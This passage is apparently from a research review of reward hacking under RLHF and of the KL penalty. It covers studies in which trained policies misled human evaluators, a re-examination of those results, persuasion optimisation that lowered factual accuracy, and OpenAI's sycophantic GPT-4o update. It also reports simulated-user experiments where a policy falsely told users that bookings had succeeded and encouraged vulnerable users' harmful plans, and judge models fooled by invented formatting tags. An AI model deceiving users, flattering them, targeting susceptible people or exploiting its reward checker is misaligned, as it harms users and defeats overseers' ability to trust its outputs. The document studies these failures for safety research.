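To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, the researchers also trained policies on correctness, rewarding a reading policy only for choosing the right answer and a programming policy only for passing every test. On a random 160 of the 250 questions, correctness went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. Evaluators of the programs also became better calibrated, so their confidence better predicted whether a program worked.

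This supports the idea that the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. However, the reading half of the control provides limited evidence because its reward ignored the arguments. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A better control would reward both right answers and good arguments, then test whether wrong answers became more convincing.

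A detector that reads a model's internal activations did little better than guessing when used to identify bad programs from the model trained on human feedback. A similar method had identified bad programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the study but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they ran the original code for the reading task, their trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The starting model that came with the code already answered B on 88.5 per cent of questions.

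The cause seemed to be that the code cut each prompt to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the length of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, and it judged the text insufficient for about 86 to 88 per cent of them. The reward models received none of the passage and had to score the policy's argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

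So on most questions the policy could only guess, and the reward model couldn't detect whether the guess was right. The policy could then raise its score only by making its argument sound better. A KL penalty would have done little to stop a policy from settling on one letter. If it went from answering B 88.5 per cent of the time to 98 per cent, the change in letter choice would have added less than 0.1 nats to its KL divergence. Even a switch to answering A 98 per cent of the time would have added only about 2 nats.

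Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern without human evaluators. With the general reward model, the proxy reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, which required Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 couldn't read passages that long. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, rewrote the reward model's instructions, and retuned the learning rate and the KL penalty. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original policy's accuracy had fallen from about 52 to 50 per cent. The exploit was gone, since the proxy reward now rose along with accuracy.

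In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but cut the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They define reward hacking as a rising proxy reward with falling accuracy, so they count this as a run without it. The run is harder to classify by the standard of Wen and colleagues, who were looking for approval that rises more than correctness does. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance could still be learning to write more convincing arguments. Only human evaluators could have settled this, and the re-examination didn't include any.

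It also covered only one of the three settings. Each run took eight large graphics processors about three days, and the researchers didn't have the computing power to test their changes one at a time. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the new model, the new instructions or the full text, but comparing their two runs suggests that the full text made most of the difference to accuracy.

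They didn't repeat the programming experiment, but they found similar problems in its code, which cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. In the forum version of their post, published in December 2025, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming.

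### The reply, and what survives

The forum version also includes a reply from the original researchers, who say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a deliberately simplified system built to show a problem, which they used to study how flawed supervision affects people. They still call the deception unintended because they neither instructed the policy to deceive nor explicitly rewarded it for deception. They say they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check a long source for every answer. They also say the prompts were shortened because popular training software often truncates text, and companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may well do the same.

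The reply is reasonable about raters. People often judge answers without reading the sources, and a reward model trained on their judgements would learn from that. But a rater who is short of time can still notice some errors, and a reward model that isn't given the passage has much less information. In the earlier experiments that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, judges who couldn't read the whole story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

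The reply is less convincing about the policy, because few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about documents it can't see. The paper also described its methods as standard and didn't mention that some passages were shortened or missing, so readers couldn't judge how realistic the experiment was. Chandna and colleagues are right that its figures shouldn't be used to estimate the effects of ordinary RLHF.

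They don't dispute that evaluators who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained. This result wasn't inevitable. The policy was trained against a reward model, not those evaluators, so it could have learned tricks that raised the score but looked absurd to a person, as many attacks on reward models do. Instead, what raised the score also worked on people. The study is therefore good evidence that persuasion can emerge when neither the policy nor the reward model can distinguish true answers from false ones.

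The re-examination adds that the same kind of training can improve accuracy when both the policy and the reward can tell which answers are correct. A single assistant can face both situations, because it answers some questions from documents in front of it and others at the edge of its knowledge, on subjects its raters can't check. It may learn to give correct answers to the first kind and merely convincing answers to the second. The programming result fits this description, since the policy could read most of the problems in full but the reward couldn't distinguish a correct program from one that passed two easy tests.

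*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from another RLHF experiment, which measured four kinds of misleading language, including "paltering", the use of true statements to give a false impression. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of responses got the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48 per cent, and all four kinds became more common on a benchmark of shopping advice. These measurements of ratings and text don't show how many people ended up believing something false.

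### Choosing replies for their effect on opinion

Wen and colleagues' policies became persuasive as a side effect. Researchers have also optimised models for persuasion on purpose, which gives some idea of how much drift is needed to make a model persuasive. The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model instructed to persuade them. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

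The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's mind. In later conversations, a language model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn, and the researchers used the one the reward model scored highest. This is best-of-n sampling, so there was no reinforcement learning and no KL penalty, but the usual formula still gives an upper bound on the KL divergence from the original model. The bound is 1.57 nats per reply with 12 candidates and 2.05 with 20, or roughly 11 to 14 nats over a conversation of seven replies. This total is about what OpenAI's researchers allowed in 2019 for a single continuation of 24 tokens.

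On open-weight Llama models, this selection moved opinions a further 2.32 points. The effect of the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the same models to imitate 9,270 successful conversations had no clear effect on persuasion. Selection worked less well on models that had already been through a developer's own training. It made no measurable difference in one experiment and added 0.80 points in another, possibly because the models' candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter.

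The selected replies were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. On the Llama models, selecting replies added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points.

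Instructions had larger effects than selection. The most persuasive instruction was to focus on facts and evidence. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. When the researchers combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training, they estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all conditions tested. In that combination, 29.7 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

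The evidence suggests that the false claims did not make the models more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up. Its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. Across the study, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims overall. Rewarding persuasion can therefore reduce accuracy even if the reward doesn't favour false claims over true ones.

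These experiments measured changes in political opinion, which are not necessarily mistakes. Someone who moves 9 points after hearing ten good arguments may be better informed than before. The drop in accuracy is closer to the kind of error that Wen and colleagues measured, but it was small in the only comparison where a reward model was the cause. The study does establish that using a learned reward to choose among a dozen ordinary replies can yield more persuasive text.

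### Whether people notice false claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell when a persuasive model is wrong. It compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. The models had instructions to persuade but no special training for it. They shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and could win cash prizes.

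The advantage came from the number of claims a model made, which was about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who had also been coached by then. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims.

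People barely noticed whether a persuader's claims were true. The share of claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up". False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. If people like these rated responses for training, their ratings would reward making many claims, with almost no pressure for the claims to be true. Professional raters with time to look things up might do better.

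Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a brief effect is enough to influence training, because raters usually judge a response right after reading it.

### An experiment that varies the penalty

None of the studies covered here varies the strength of the KL penalty and then measures how often people are wrong. That would be the most direct test of whether the penalty discourages gibberish much more than persuasion. Several come close. Stiennon and colleagues varied the penalty and collected human judgements, but they measured which summaries people preferred and had no independent record of the truth. Wen and colleagues had such a record, but reported only one level of training for each reward.

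Two 2026 papers each include part of the design. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* varies how hard a policy is optimised, partly by changing n in best-of-n. It measures how often the model agrees with a user's false belief, but not whether the user was misled. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to make a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more persuasive. The penalty's coefficient is fixed at 0.05, and the targets of persuasion seem to be simulated characters with hidden psychological profiles rather than people.

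The missing experiment would train one starting model against one reward model at several penalty strengths, including zero, and have people judge the outputs under a time limit on questions with known answers. If the formula for the best penalised policy is a good guide, people should accept wrong answers about as often as they do from the starting model when the penalty is very strong. They should accept more as the penalty weakens and the arguments improve, then far fewer if the text turns to gibberish. It would count against this account if wrong answers became no more convincing at any penalty that left the text fluent. In at least one version, both the policy and the reward model would need to see the full passage, to avoid repeating the dispute over Wen and colleagues' results.

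Researchers might not need a separate training run for each penalty strength. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty acts much like stopping training earlier, so people could judge a single policy at several stages of training, though that finding comes from one setting in which a reward model was the judge. The human evaluation would be feasible either way. At three minutes a question, judging one policy on 250 questions takes 12.5 hours, so six penalty strengths would take 75 hours, half the evaluator time used in Wen and colleagues' study.

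## Deployed assistants and present training practice

Released assistants provide rougher evidence than a controlled experiment because developers disclose little about the training. The best-documented failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within a week.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

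OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

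OpenAI trains its chat models to imitate good responses, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the result. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

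A hypothetical example shows how new weights could do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on users' thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer scores half a point lower overall. With equal weights, it scores half a point higher. Suppose also that the reference policy flatters 10 per cent of the time and β is 0.2. By the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy, the 0.7/0.3 weights cut flattery to about 1 per cent of answers, while equal weights raise it to 58 per cent. The KL divergence in the second case is only 0.69 nats.

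OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users also seemed to like the new model. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one measured much the same thing as the new reward. If the policy had learned to win undeserved approval, that would have appeared as an improvement in the trial.

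Some experts who tried the model before release said it felt slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but their testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. It has promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements look good.

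Neither account mentions a KL penalty. OpenAI may have used a strong one, a weak one or none, so the episode isn't evidence that a penalty failed. The accounts also leave out the weights of the reward signals and the size of users' preference in the trial. They don't describe a version of the model trained without the thumbs data, which would show how much of the flattery came from that signal. They do establish that users' approval was part of the reward and that the resulting flattery was fluent enough to pass OpenAI's tests.

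### Training on simulated users

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied training with users' approval as the only reward. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these labels with KTO, a relative of direct preference optimization that doesn't need pairs of responses, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

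Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking tool failed without users seeing the error, and the policy learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In a setting modelled on therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to gamble, drink or steal. When users asked whether to try something risky, it left out the drawbacks. It also agreed with users who asked about politics, however extreme their views were. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

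Some users would probably not reward such answers, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues made only some users susceptible and had the rest prefer honest advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, which for susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice. In a variation without the notes, both kinds of user started with identical messages, so the policy had to tell them apart as the conversation went on. It still behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with others.

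KTO also has a coefficient β that keeps the policy near a reference. It was 0.1 in most runs, so the policies learned to manipulate users despite some restraint on drift. An average KL divergence can also hide targeted behaviour. If a policy diverges from the reference by 10 nats with 2 per cent of users and not at all with the rest, its average divergence is 0.2 nats. Averaging doesn't reduce the penalty in each harmful conversation, but a developer watching the average would see almost no change.

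Standard published tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the targeting. The policy trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same on them as the starting model. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75 per cent of the training set, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Discarding conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the policy from falsely telling users that bookings had succeeded, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice.

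The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers told them what to like, such as hearing a chatbot affirm a decision to overspend. The results therefore can't show how many real people reward harmful advice, but they do show that training can find such people even if they are rare.

### How users differ from paid raters

A developer can train paid raters, give them written instructions and dismiss those who do badly, as OpenAI did in its 2020 work on summarization. Users get no such guidance, and they may approve of an answer because it was right or because it cheered them up. They also often react before they know how the advice turned out. A thumbs-up rates only one answer, while a rater who sees a flattering answer next to a candid one is more likely to notice what the flattering one left out.

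User feedback costs the developer almost nothing, and users know what they were asking for, while a rater has to guess. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Williams and colleagues emphasise that during training the model usually has no information about the rater who will judge a response, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who chat with the model are an exception, since they reveal things about themselves as they write. By contrast, the model may have a great deal of information about a user, from the conversation or stored memories, and can learn what works on that kind of person. Williams and colleagues therefore expect real users to be easier to exploit than the paid evaluators whom Wen and colleagues studied. This is plausible, but neither group measured it.

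### Rewards that a program can check

In much recent training, a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or a piece of code and assigns the reward, without any measure of approval. This removes one of the main reasons for a KL penalty, which is to keep the policy close to the text the reward model learned from, because the reward model is reliable only there. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one is as reliable on strange text as on ordinary text, so the gibberish that once scored well with a review classifier would get no reward.

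*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives another reason to drop the penalty. A model that learns to reason at length before answering can move far from its starting point, so the developers saw no need to restrict the drift. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other, and rewrote their problems so that every answer was a whole number and easy to check. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 50 on a mathematics competition, compared with 30 for a standard method. The paper's breakdown of that gain by technique doesn't include removing the penalty, so it isn't evidence that the removal helped.

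Training with rewards checked by a program can still produce gibberish. *DAPO* reports that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. To address this, it gives long responses more influence on training, so that bad patterns in them count for more, and penalises excessive length.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), which describes a Chinese open-weight model, also drops the KL penalty when training on mathematics, code and science. A later stage uses mixed rewards, including a reward model trained on human preferences, and the paper doesn't specify whether this stage has a KL penalty. The stage includes separate training against mixed languages, repetition and formatting mistakes. Each of these faults often appears in less than 1 per cent of outputs, so the developers collect prompts that tend to trigger them and penalise the faults directly. This targets crude text more precisely than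 a KL penalty, which penalises all drift, but it works only on faults that the developers have already identified.

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, calls training without a KL term common practice and reports no overoptimization from it. Both statements apply only to the final stage of training, when the model learns from checked answers. Before that, the model learns from preferences through direct preference optimization, and Lambert notes that the parameter β still limits drift there.

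During reinforcement learning, the final training stage, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 70.7 to 78.1, but its chat score fell. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges chat responses, it scored 78.6 after the preference stage, 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 69.1 after 2,300. No matching run used a KL penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty would have preserved the chat score. The 7-billion-parameter model's chat score rose slightly in the final stage.

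Some developers drop the penalty to save memory. Calculating it usually requires keeping a second model loaded, and for *Aryabhata 2* (2026) the two models wouldn't fit on the available graphics processors.

### Where the penalty remains

Checking answers gives a reliable reward only if the checker is reliable. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared checkers for mathematics answers during training. Training stayed stable with a rule-based checker, but when the checker was a language model fine-tuned for the job, the policy learned to exploit it and the true reward fell steeply towards the end.

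Other rewards are only partly checkable. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trains agents to operate software by comparing each action with one that a demonstrator took. A match is reliable evidence of a good action, but a different action may also be good. The paper notes that many recipes for checked rewards omit the KL penalty for efficiency, but it keeps the penalty because of this ambiguity. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for materials science, uses the penalty to prevent its language from deteriorating, its format from drifting and its outputs from exploiting the reward. Ziegler and colleagues gave much the same reasons for the penalty in 2019.

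A penalty can also stabilise training when the reward is accurate. In small experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) where rewards came only at the end of a task, a standard method collapsed without a KL term, and its error rose during training. The term penalised drift from the policy that had generated the latest batch of responses, so it slowed each update but didn't tie the policy to a fixed starting point.

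It is hard to say how common the original KL penalty is. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, open recipes such as those of DeepSeek and Kimi include a KL penalty or something close to it, but it isn't public whether the leading closed laboratories do. In June 2026, the institute also reported a preliminary finding that a KL penalty can leave a model's written reasoning looking ordinary while an exploit persists.

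*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL limit keeps the rate of exploits low only if the limit is small and the reference policy seldom produces exploits. For example, if the reference policy exploits the checker once in 1,000 responses, a limit of 0.1 nats keeps the rate below 4 per cent, but a limit of 5 nats would let it reach about 80 per cent.

### Gradient regularisation as a replacement

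In February 2026, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposed replacing the KL penalty with the penalty on steepness described earlier, which discourages the policy from settling on sharp peaks of the reward. It also compared the KL penalty under two kinds of reward, using small Qwen 2.5 models trained on school mathematics problems. In some runs a program checked the answers, and in others a language model with 1.5 billion parameters judged them. The table gives the share of new problems that each policy got right.

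| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty reduced the smaller policy's accuracy by about 8 points and made little difference to the larger one. When a language model judged them, the larger policy trained without a penalty ended up getting almost every answer wrong. Unpenalised training produced excessive brackets and invented formatting tags that fooled the judge, even though the judge had been given the correct answer. With the KL penalty, the larger policy finished 18 points above its starting accuracy. The case for the penalty therefore depends heavily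 on how easily the policy can fool whatever provides the reward.

The gradient penalty did best in all four rows, and also with reward models trained on preferences between chat responses. A policy with 3 billion parameters beat the reference answers 59.2 per cent of the time with the gradient penalty, 52.8 per cent with the KL penalty and 44.2 per cent with neither. The researchers had tuned the strength of each penalty. At 1.5 billion parameters the gradient penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was smaller, at 29.2 per cent to 27.6. The advantage was clearest with less accurate reward models. With the most accurate one, a KL penalty with periodic resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty adds little to training time. In one set of runs it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

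These results are promising for crude exploits but provide little evidence about persuasive ones. In the chat experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so, as in tests with a gold reward model, the evaluation would miss flaws that the judge itself overlooks. The researchers also warn that the size of the gradient could be falsely reassuring where the reward is wrong over a broad region, though they didn't see this happen.

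*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a more general reason for doubt. Suppose a checker accepts two answers to a question, one right and one wrong. If we swapped which of them was right, the rewards, the gradients and the KL divergence from the reference would all stay the same. Training would proceed in the same way, so neither penalty can be relied on to favour the right answer. The gradient method's theory avoids this conclusion by assuming that similar responses have similar true quality, but this may not hold for the answers a checker gets wrong. The argument applies equally to a rater who approves of both a sound answer and a persuasive false one. To separate them, training needs information about which answer is true.
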